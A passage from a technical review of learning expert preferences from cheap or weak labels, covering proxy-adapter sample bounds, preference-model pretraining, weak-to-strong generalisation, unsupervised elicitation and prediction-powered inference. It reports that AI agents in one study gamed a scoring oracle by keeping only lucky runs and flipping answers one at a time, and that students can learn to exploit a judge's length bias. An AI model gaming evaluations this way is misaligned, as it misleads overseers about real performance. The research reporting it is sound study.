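None of these conditions depends on how often the proxy is right. A judge whose scores were the exact reverse of the expert's would usually pick the worse answer, but it could still meet all four conditions, and a few expert labels would reveal the reversal. A judge that agrees with the expert on 95% of cases but can't tell morning headaches from evening ones does not meet them. By contrast, when the two sources are combined in a weighted average, any gap between the proxy's values and the expert's limits how much the cheap labels help.

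### Training in two stages

Zhu and colleagues prove that, under the four conditions, the two policies can share all their parts but one:

$$\pi_P = \varphi \circ \Theta \circ \tau, \qquad \pi_E = \varphi \circ \Theta \circ h \circ \tau$$

The formulas read from right to left. The encoder τ maps a prompt to D + 1 nonnegative weights that sum to one. The matrix Θ maps these weights to a point in V, and the decoder φ maps that point to a distribution over answers. The expert's policy has one extra part, the adapter h, which changes the weights before Θ is applied.

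Suppose D = 2 and the three weights stand for stress, a brain problem and a heart problem. (The weights in a real encoder need not have such clear meanings.) The student's encoder gives a morning headache the weights 0.85, 0.15 and 0, and the decoder suggests painkillers. With expert labels, the adapter learns to change these weights to 0.2, 0.8 and 0. The same decoder then gives the advice the student would give a patient with an obvious neurological problem. The adapter receives only the weights, so it can't distinguish between two patients whose weights are the same. It also can't make the decoder recommend a test that the student never orders.

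The developer first fits the encoder, matrix and decoder together on the N proxy pairs, using the ordinary DPO loss, until they reproduce the proxy's policy. The developer then freezes all three, inserts the adapter and trains only the adapter on the n expert pairs, with the same loss. A suitable adapter exists for any encoder, matrix and decoder that reproduce the proxy's policy exactly, so the developer doesn't have to find a particular combination. Zhu and colleagues say that training on both datasets at once might be more efficient, but they keep the stages separate so that they can count the expert labels.

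### How many expert labels the bounds require

The proof divides the space of weights into cells so small that the adapter's output barely changes within a cell. Specifying an adapter then amounts to choosing one output for each cell, and the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to the number of cells. With ten cells in each direction, two dimensions have 100 cells, three have 1,000 and ten have 10 billion.

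Leaving out the term for the desired confidence and a constant that depends on the range of the scores, the bound is

$$n \approx \frac{D}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{96K\sqrt{D}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{D} \times \text{(a logarithmic factor)}$$

With this many expert pairs, the average loss on the training data is within ε of the average loss on new data, for every policy the adapter could produce. K measures how much the adapter, matrix and decoder together can magnify a small difference in the weights.

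Without the proxy, the developer has to learn the expert's policy directly from a general-purpose embedding, a list of D' numbers that describes each prompt. The bound has nearly the same form, but with D' in place of D, including in the exponent. Zhu and colleagues assume that D' is much larger than D. With ε = 0.1 and every unknown constant set to 1, the bounds come to:

| Method | Dimensions | Expert labels |
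|---|---|---|
| Adapter on a frozen proxy model | D = 1 | 660,000 |
| Adapter on a frozen proxy model | D = 2 | 2.7 billion |
| Adapter on a frozen proxy model | D = 3 | 10 trillion |
| No proxy data | D' = 10 | 5 × 10³⁵ |

For the adapter, each extra dimension multiplies the bound by about 4,000. Greater precision also raises the bound more in high dimensions, since halving ε multiplies it by at least 16 when D = 2 and by at least 4,096 when D' = 10. If the adapter has to magnify differences 85 times as strongly, as it might for the headaches above, the bound for D = 2 becomes about 7,000 times as large.

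These numbers are no use for setting a budget. Even with D = 1, the expert labels would cost $2.6 million at ProMedical's price of $4 each, whereas Mallen and Belrose needed only ten labels to make GPT-4o-mini accurate on their task. The theorem is useful for showing that, if the conditions hold, the number of expert labels needed depends on how many ways the answers can vary, not on how many ways the prompts can.

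### Gaps in the argument

The proofs of both bounds show only that a certain number of labels is sufficient, although the paper writes the bounds with Ω, which computer scientists normally use for the minimum necessary. Comparing the bounds therefore doesn't prove that learning without the proxy requires more expert labels. Proving that would take a lower bound showing that every method without proxy data needs at least some large number of expert labels.

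Such a limit is plausible for an arbitrary policy in D' dimensions, because a learner with fewer labels than cells has no information about some of the cells. Under the paper's conditions, however, the expert's policy depends on only D numbers, and a good method might find them from expert labels alone. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) proves a similar result for reward models with many features. If only k of the d features matter, the achievable error falls from about d/n to about k log(d/k)/n, without any proxy data. With 20 relevant features out of 4,096, reaching the same error takes about 1/38 as many labels, ignoring constants.

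The analysis also assumes that the first stage has recovered the encoder, matrix and decoder exactly. Zhu and colleagues call this a reasonable approximation when the proxy dataset is much larger than the expert one. But learning the proxy's policy from scratch is itself a problem in D' dimensions, and the paper's only bound for such a problem is the exponential one. In the example, that bound requires 5 × 10³⁵ proxy pairs, more than any developer could afford. The theory therefore moves the exponential requirement from the expert labels to the proxy labels without removing it. And if the first stage produces an encoder that confuses morning and evening headaches, training the adapter on more expert labels won't help. The developer would have to unfreeze the encoder, and the bound on expert labels would no longer apply.

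Nobody can confirm the conditions from data, because they concern whole distributions over every possible prompt, while a developer sees only a few comparisons on some prompts. The conditions are also unlikely to hold exactly. Training multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the scores, and a real language model gives responses slightly different probabilities when a question is reworded. Hardly any two prompts will therefore have identical distributions under either policy. The requirement of shared level sets is then met almost trivially, but image inclusion is almost impossible to satisfy because it requires exact matches. The preprint gives no bound for conditions that hold only approximately.

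A developer can still look for violations, for example by asking experts about two prompts from each of several groups that the encoder treats alike. If the experts would disagree with the grouping in 5% of groups, checking 59 randomly chosen groups gives a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. This assumes that each check correctly determines whether the experts disagree with the grouping, which may take several expert labels per prompt.

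### Weaker conditions and related results

The 2024 preprint had no experiments, but its authors said they were working on some and on relaxing the conditions. Zhu and colleagues list three conditions in their poster for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The Lipschitz inequality now also replaces the shared level sets condition, because if the proxy treats two prompts identically, its distance between them is zero, so the expert's distance must be zero too. The new version drops the unnecessary half of the old condition, so a proxy may now distinguish between prompts that the expert treats identically. The abstract of their conference paper describes only theoretical results.

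The poster illustrates the conditions with a toy problem that has three possible answers and D = 1. The proxy's log-probabilities are the expert's divided by 5, so where the expert's odds for one answer over another are 32 to 1, the proxy's are only 2 to 1. The proxy ranks every answer correctly but with too little confidence, so the adapter only has to learn to multiply by 5. A proxy that makes actual errors, such as a student doctor who misses tumours, is much harder to correct.

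Similar savings appear in transfer learning. *Sample Complexity of Transfer Learning* (2026) describes earlier bounds under which, once a model has learned a good representation from other tasks, the number of labels needed for a new task depends on the size of that representation rather than the size of the raw input.

Some work on preferences makes the simpler assumption that people judge answers by the same features but weigh them differently. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) learns one set of features for several groups of people with different preferences. LoRe (2025) learns a small set of basic reward functions from many people's comparisons, then fits a mixture of them to each new user. According to its developer's research overview, LoRe needs only 5 to 10 comparisons per user and predicts preferences 12% more accurately than earlier methods. The same method could learn the basic reward functions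 from cheap labellers and then fit the mixture to an expert. This would fail if the expert cared about something that none of the cheap labellers noticed.

Other methods don't need the proxy and the expert to share an encoder. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) starts from several flawed reward models and collects reliable feedback during training. It borrows from whichever candidate policy has the highest value. The candidates include a policy learned from the feedback collected so far, so the learner doesn't have to depend on the flawed models. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences to correct a proxy reward function. It proves that the total loss from imperfect choices over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. In its test problems, the best policy under the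 proxy reward ranked between the 12th and 19th percentile under the true reward. But the reward in those problems was linear in known features, which removes much of the difficulty of finding a good representation.

### Preference-model pretraining

Anthropic's researchers had tried a practical version of the two stages in 2021, called preference-model pretraining. Between ordinary language-model training and the final reward-model training, they added a stage on millions of cheap comparisons from Stack Exchange and Reddit votes and from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. The final stage used far fewer comparisons, on tasks such as summarising posts and judging ethical questions.

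With 500 comparisons in the final stage, the extra training clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the large models still improved, but by less. For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the savings were greatest below about 10,000 comparisons.

The cheap data helped more when the researchers used its rankings to label texts instead of training on the rankings directly. For each pair, they labelled the higher-ranked text "good" and the other "bad", then trained the model to prefer each text with its correct label over the same text with the wrong one. Compared with training on the original rankings, this raised final accuracy by about 5 points with 500 comparisons and by 2 points with 5,000. Their explanation was that a model trained on rankings has to unlearn the forum's order before it can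 learn a new one, while the simpler task teaches it useful features without strong preferences. This fits the idea of keeping the proxy's representation and replacing its judgements, although the final stage retrained the whole model instead of adding an adapter to a frozen one.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, repeated the approach on a larger scale, with 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They then trained reward models on three preference datasets, with and without the forum stage. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters, on three of their tests:

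| Test | 7,000 pairs, without → with | 100,000 pairs, without → with | 800,000 pairs, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking correct maths solutions | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Picking correct code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Predicting users' votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

On all three tests, 7,000 pairs with the forum stage beat 100,000 without it. This is only a rough measure of the saving, because the datasets differ in origin as well as size. The gains also mostly shrink as the amount of preference data grows, and some scores fell. With 800,000 pairs, accuracy on a different maths test fell from 87.8% to 86.2%.

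The source of the votes mattered more than their subject. With 800,000 pairs from each source, a smaller model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board predicted users' votes on chatbot answers with 62.9% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for training on all of Stack Exchange and 55.1% for Reddit. The amount of cheap data also affected the model's bias towards long answers. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of forum pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter. With more data, the second figure kept rising while the first stayed about the same. Stopping the first stage too early may therefore produce a model that favours long answers more than the voters did.

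Wang and colleagues write that developers have rarely used forum votes at scale. Developers usually train the reward model directly on preference pairs, so ordinary pretraining has to supply the representation. Some newer reward models write out their criteria and reasoning before they judge. *Rationale Matters* (2026) trains one such model to judge answers about images, using a proxy judge to check whether the model's criteria are useful. The final reward model was best when the proxy had trained on 5,000 examples and got worse at 7,500 and 10,000, because the proxy began to overfit. The researchers had no direct test of the proxy's quality, so they had to train the full system with each version of the proxy to compare them.

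## Can a model learn more than its cheap labels contain?

The methods described so far all use at least a few expensive labels. There may be none for some tasks, such as judging a million lines of code too complicated for any engineer to check. Zhu and colleagues showed that cheap labels alone can't reveal where an expert would disagree with the proxy. But if a pretrained model already contains the knowledge needed to answer correctly, cheap labels may only have to indicate what the developer is asking for. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a stronger model trained on a weaker labeller's labels becomes more accurate than those labels.

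### Small models supervising large ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used small models as stand-ins for human labellers in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the large model on correct labels to find out what the student could have achieved with perfect supervision. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

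Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 85%, the PGR is 10/25, or 0.4. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0.

On 22 language tasks, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. In reward modelling, where the student had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20% even when the two models were fairly close in size. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap in some closely matched pairs,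 but almost none of it with the weakest supervisors.

Burns and colleagues improved on these figures, but no single method worked for every task. On the language tasks, they added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradict the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to generate the ChatGPT conversations, without preference labels, which raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. When they also stopped training at the best point, the PGR reached 30 to 40%, but finding that point required correct labels.

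The experiments may make the problem look easier than it is. The pretraining text probably contained many of the answers, at least indirectly, whereas nobody has written down the right answers to questions beyond human ability. GPT-4 also had little practice at imitating GPT-2. A model trained on human writing is very good at predicting what people will say, so it could copy human labellers' mistakes much more easily.

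### Results with newer models

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) repeated the exercise with Alibaba's Qwen models, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter one. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on chat preferences, and the best method reached a PGR of 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. After five days and about $18,000, the agents had a method with a PGR of 0.97.

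One of the agents' simpler methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, based on both models' confidence and whether they agree. It trains the student on the resulting probabilities instead of the labels, then uses the student's predictions to improve the estimates.

The student never trained on correct labels, but the search for a method depended on them. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and each score revealed a little about the right answers. Some agents exploited this by keeping only the luckiest of many training runs, or by changing one answer at a time to see whether the score rose. Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, with some retuning. The second-best reached 0.75 on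 maths but made the coding results worse. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's own preferences poorly, because they asked it only for a one-letter choice between two answers.

Students can also beat their teachers at longer reasoning. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a larger model learned from a smaller one specialised in maths, using only maths problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the student's score rose from 38.9% to 56.5%, passing its teacher's 51.8%. Ordinary distillation, which trains the student to match the teacher's word probabilities, reached 54.4%. On an instruction-following test, ordinary distillation lowered the student's score from 26.3% to 25.9%, while the paper's method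 raised it to 27.0%.

These results are good but not typical. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) notes that weak supervision usually recovers only part of the gap, and *Trust Functions* (2026) likewise describes a persistent gap between students of weak teachers and models trained on correct labels.

### Why a student can correct its teacher

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. It attributes the gain to the two models having learned different things, so each can be right where the other is wrong. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for a simple network. The student learns the easy features of the task from the teacher and gets the hard ones,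 which the teacher can't represent, from its own pretraining.

Part of the gain can also come from the student averaging out noise that the teacher picked up from a small training set. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves for one type of regression that when such noise dominates the teacher's error, a well-tuned student's error can always fall faster than the teacher's as the amount of data grows.

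Systematic mistakes are harder to correct, but *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows how a student can correct them. In the paper's example, the teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and otherwise not at all. The rule mislabels a favourable review that praises a "horrible" villain, but correctly labels a paraphrase that calls the villain "incredible". A student that treats paraphrases alike can't copy the first label without contradicting the second. If enough of the mislabelled reviews have correctly labelled paraphrases like this, the student contradicts more of the teacher's labels by copying its mistakes than by correcting them.

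The proof measures these connections with a number c. Any sufficiently large group of correctly labelled reviews, making up a share p of them all, must have neighbours among more than a share cp of the mislabelled ones. Suppose the teacher mislabels a fraction e of the reviews in one class. For a student that always treats neighbours alike and fits the labels reasonably well,

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{disagreement with the teacher} + e\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

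Lang and colleagues estimated these quantities for a simple classifier built on a pretrained model's representation of each review. The errors below are the worst of five training runs, and the bound is a tighter version of the formula above:

| Reviews | Rule's error | c | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. With equal numbers of each, its overall error would be about 20%, only slightly below the rule's 22%. The larger benefit was on reviews that the rule could not label because they contained neither word or equal numbers of both. The student was wrong on only 16% of the negative reviews in this group and 29% of the positive ones.

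This depends on the student's representation. A classifier that only counts words could reproduce the rule's labels perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and it would learn nothing else.

### The geometry of disagreement

When the labels are numerical scores, the gain can be calculated more directly. Suppose a student's pretraining has taught it the right pattern of scores for four answers, and fine-tuning only sets the scale by multiplying them all by one number. The teacher overrates the first answer and underrates the second:

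| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Teacher's score | 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Student's score | 2.2 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −2.2 |

The student gets as close as it can to the teacher's scores by multiplying the correct scores by 1.1. The teacher's average squared error is 0.5, and the average squared difference between student and teacher is 0.475. The student's average squared error is 0.025, which is exactly 0.5 minus 0.475.

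Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove the general rule. Think of each set of scores as a point in space, with squared distance equal to the average squared difference. Let t be the correct scores, w the teacher's and s the student's. Fine-tuning takes the student to the point nearest w among all those it can reach. Assume that it could reach t, and that the set of reachable points is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A small step from s towards t then stays within the set, so it can't bring the student closer to w. The angle at s in the triangle wst must therefore be at least 90 degrees, since otherwise a small step would shorten the distance. By Pythagoras,

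$$\|w-t\|^2 \;\ge\; \|w-s\|^2 + \|s-t\|^2$$

The left side is the teacher's error, and the terms on the right are the disagreement between student and teacher and the student's error. So the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement.

Lang's bound, by contrast, gives a weaker guarantee when the student disagrees more with the teacher. It covers any student, including one that disagrees with the teacher where the teacher is right, whereas the geometric result covers only a student that fits the teacher's scores as closely as it can.

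The set of reachable points is convex if fine-tuning changes only the model's last layer, but generally not if it changes all the weights. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the cross-entropy loss used for classification and partly relaxes the convexity assumption. The result also assumes that the student could reach the correct scores. If its lowest possible squared error is ε, the bound gets worse by a multiple of √ε. An ε of 0.01 adds some multiple of 0.1, which could cancel the whole gain. Training on a limited number of weak labels N also adds error terms that shrink only as N^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

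A developer can measure the disagreement between student and teacher without expensive labels, but it is not a reliable estimate of the improvement. A student too limited to learn the task will also disagree with its teacher, and may be no better.

### When the student copies the mistakes

Now suppose answer 1 is long, answer 2 is short, and fine-tuning can also adjust how many points the student adds for length. The student can then match the teacher exactly by adding a point to the long answer and taking one from the short one. Their disagreement falls to zero, and the student's error rises from 0.025 to 0.5. The student could still have reached the correct scores, and the inequality still holds, but the inequality no longer guarantees any improvement. Any capable language model can detect length, so a student can easily copy a judge's mistake of preferring long answers.

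More cheap labels can make the student worse here, because with enough of them it can learn its teacher's flaws too. In the weighted average described earlier, extra cheap labels at worst stopped helping. Burns and colleagues point out that a student that fit the weak labels perfectly on unlimited data would have a PGR of zero. When the gap between the models was large, the student's reward modelling accuracy often rose and then fell within its first pass through the weak labels. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found the same pattern when large models learned to predict text from smaller ones. The student did better than its teacher only when the training data was limited. With enough data, its loss rose again until it matched the teacher's.

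In OpenAI's experiments, larger students repeated their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. Training on the flawed labels also improved the student's internal representation of the task. A simple classifier trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy using the original model's representation, and 78% using the model's representation after fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

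Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, are more pessimistic about training directly on weak labels. They describe the strong model as a mixture of concepts, such as the characters it could adopt, and the aim is to make it use one of them. In their example, the developer wants GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate, and the weak teacher is Falcon 7B, a small open model. Falcon got the style right but the facts wrong, such as naming the wrong actor when asked who played Billy the Kid in a particular film. After fine-tuning on Falcon's answers, GPT-3.5 talked like a pirate but failed a simple rhyming task it could do before.

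In their mathematical version, fine-tuning ends up somewhere between the starting model and the weak labels, with η setting how strongly it holds on to the starting model. Both are biased, and the expected error is at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2 b_{\text{weak}} + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2 b_{\text{start}}$$

where the two b's are squared biases. (The full bound has a third term, which is never negative.) If the weak labels have a squared bias of 0.1 and the starting model 0.4, the best choice is η = 0.25, and the error is still at least 0.08 however many weak labels the developer collects. Jain and colleagues' weighted average has a similar formula, but one of its two sources was unbiased. This doesn't contradict the geometric result either, because the student in this model is flexible enough to reproduce the teacher's bias exactly.

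Somerstep and colleagues propose using the weak labels only to identify the concept. The developer puts several of Falcon's answers into a prompt as examples and asks the original GPT-3.5 to answer a new question in the same way. GPT-3.5 copies the pirate style from the examples but relies on its own knowledge for the facts, and correctly names Paul Newman. The developer then fine-tunes on these new answers. The proof assumes that the teacher's mistakes don't resemble any of the other concepts in the strong model. Random factual errors probably meet this condition, but a consistent preference for long answers may not, because the strong model could treat length as the concept to copy.

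### Demonstrations and comparisons

Developers usually train a chatbot first on demonstrations, which are complete example answers, and then on comparisons. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested what happens when both are unreliable. A small model wrote the demonstrations, and another version of it, trained as a judge, made the comparisons. The experiments covered four combinations of model and task, with student models of 7 or 70 billion parameters and tasks in school maths, database code and safe instruction-following.

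After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the student to reproduce the demonstrations, the student outperformed the small model in all four cases but fell well short of its performance with correct demonstrations. DPO on the unreliable comparisons then helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the student worse. On the maths task, DPO did help when the comparisons were correct, even though the student had first been trained on flawed demonstrations.

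Ye and colleagues trace the problem to DPO's penalty β, which keeps the student close to its starting model. The student learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when β was low, but a high β kept it too close to the starting model to unlearn the errors it got from the demonstrations. Only a narrow range of values in between improved the student.

They got better results by using the comparisons to repair the demonstrations. The student writes an alternative to each demonstration, the unreliable judge chooses between the two, and its choice goes into the dataset for the next round of supervised fine-tuning. A wrong choice leaves only one bad answer in the dataset, and supervised fine-tuning can tolerate some bad answers. This method did better than DPO in all four cases, and again when people working under time pressure supplied the demonstrations and comparisons for a 70-billion-parameter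 model. OpenAI's reward-modelling results also suggest that weak preference labels are a poor way to draw out what a strong model knows, although OpenAI tested only the reward model and not a chatbot trained with it.

### Labels without a labeller

If the knowledge is already in the model, the developer might not need a teacher. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label its own data. They look for the set of labels that maximises

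$$\lambda \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}\big) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all follow a single idea. For 100 examples, the sum is about −11 if the model gives every label a 90% probability and −51 if it gives each 60%. The second part enforces simple logic, such as that A and B can't each be better than the other. Without it, the search can end with the same label on every example.

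Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm starts from about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it recover from a bad start. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

The table compares this with training on reference labels and on labels from GPT-4o. The reference labels are correct ones, except for helpfulness, where they come from crowd workers:

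| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | Model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

People scored only about 60% on the last task, so the method drew out an ability that the model would not have learned from human labels. Wen and colleagues also found that the model's own labels worked better than equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random. They suspect this is because the model's own labels fit its understanding of the task.

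In a larger test, the researchers used the method to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they don't establish that people would rate the two assistants equally.

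The extra information has to come from pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats the pretrained model as a prior, which specifies which behaviours are plausible before any labels arrive. The search for consistent labels uses no supervision, but the paper describes the whole pipeline as semi-supervised because the prior comes from training on a vast amount of text.

A model's prior can't supply a preference that nobody has expressed. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who likes any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better, and it did no better than chance at predicting the reader's choices. A few labels from the reader would have given the model some evidence of what they liked.

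The method can also produce labels that follow the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods, including one that needs less computation and repeatedly prompts a model with its own earlier labels. Some used no labels, and others used correct labels from a much easier task. When the prompt for a maths problem mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods produced labels that followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts. Most also produced labels that were about as confident on questions of political values, which have no correct answer, as on maths.

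When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no method that relied on those examples was good at telling safe commands from malicious ones. A method trained on correct labels from an easy number-comparison task did better. It ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter one. Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures because they had correct labels for the test examples. They warn that without such labels, a method in a real application could keep failing unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

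## How far can a few correct labels repair a large set of AI labels?

With a few hundred correct labels, a developer can measure an AI judge's average error and subtract it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a general method for combining a few real measurements with many model predictions. Its data came from fields such as astronomy, genomics and ecology, but the method also works for an AI judge's verdicts.

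Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's medical answers physicians would accept. An AI judge marks 10,000 answers and accepts 70% of them. Physicians mark another 200, chosen at random, and accept 80%. The judge marks the same 200 and accepts 72%, so its acceptance rate is 8 points too low. Adding 8 points to the original 70% gives a corrected estimate of 78%.

In symbols, let y be the expert's verdict on an answer (1 for acceptable, 0 for not) and f the judge's. The estimate is

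$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{cheap}} f \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{expensive}} (y - f)$$

The judge's bias shifts both averages of f by the same amount, so it cancels out. This works for any judge, however bad, as long as the n items are a random sample of the same kind of answers as the other N. If physicians see only the answers that are difficult for the judge, the method measures the judge's error on those answers instead of its error overall. With random sampling, Angelopoulos and colleagues also get valid confidence intervals for averages, quantiles and regression coefficients.

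A bad judge still makes the estimate noisier. Its variance is Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n, and the second term grows with every disagreement. Suppose the judge and the physicians disagree on 32 of the 200 answers, with the judge too strict on 24 and too lenient on 8. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of 2.8 points, the same as the physicians' 200 verdicts would give alone. With a worse judge, the corrected estimate would be noisier than one based only on the physicians' verdicts.

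### Tuning the correction

*PPI++* (2023), a follow-up that shares some authors with the original, fixes this by adapting the method to the quality of the predictions. For an average, this means using the judge only in part:

$$\bar{y}_n + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n\right)$$

Here ȳ is the average of the expert labels, and the two f̄ are the judge's averages on the cheap and the expensive items. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. In the example, the judge accepted 72% of the answers in the physicians' sample but only 70% of those in the larger sample, which suggests that the physicians happened to get slightly better answers than usual. The estimate should therefore be a little lower than their 80%, and λ determines how much lower.

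Let s² be the variance of y, v the variance of f and c their covariance. Adding up the variances of the three averages gives

$$\frac{s^2}{n} - \frac{2\lambda c}{n} + \lambda^2 v\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

This is smallest when λ = (c/v) · N/(n+N). Substituting that value, and writing r = c/(s√v) for the correlation between the judge and the expert, leaves

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\left(1 - r^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

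The resulting variance is never larger than s²/n, the variance of an estimate from the expert labels alone. In the example, r is 0.58 and the best λ is 0.51, which gives an estimate of 79% with a standard error of 2.3 points. The physicians would have had to mark about 300 answers to get the same standard error without the judge, so a judge with 84% accuracy saved them a third of the work.

As N grows, the effective sample size approaches n/(1 − r²). Cheap labels therefore multiply the effective number of expensive labels by a fixed factor, whereas in the weighted average described earlier they added a fixed number to it.

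The factor is easy to calculate when half the answers are acceptable and the judge, with accuracy a, errs equally often in both directions. Both variances are then 1/4, the covariance is (2a − 1)/4, and r = 2a − 1. The table assumes unlimited cheap labels. Its last column gives the number of expert labels needed to estimate the share of acceptable answers to within 5 percentage points. Without a judge, this takes 385 expert labels.

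| Judge's accuracy | r | Saving without tuning | Saving with tuning | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.8× | 1.2× | 323 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.3× | 1.6× | 246 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 1.7× | 2.0× | 196 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.5× | 2.8× | 139 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.0× | 5.3× | 73 |

Improving the judge's accuracy from 90% to 95% saves proportionally more labels than improving it from 70% to 85%. With only ten cheap labels for each expensive one, the saving at 95% falls from a factor of 5.3 to 3.8, so the best ratio of cheap to expensive labels depends on their prices.

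### When the judge is no better than the model

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that for yes-or-no labels on randomly chosen items, no unbiased method has a lower variance than the tuned correction. The proof uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a standard limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be. The proof treats the judge as a black box and doesn't use the content of the prompts.

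Their main theorem concerns new models that may be better than the judge. Let b be the share of the model's answers that are correct. If the share of verdicts the judge gets right is at least 1/2 but no more than b, then r² is at most 1/2. In that case, no unbiased correction can save more than half the expensive labels, even with unlimited cheap ones.

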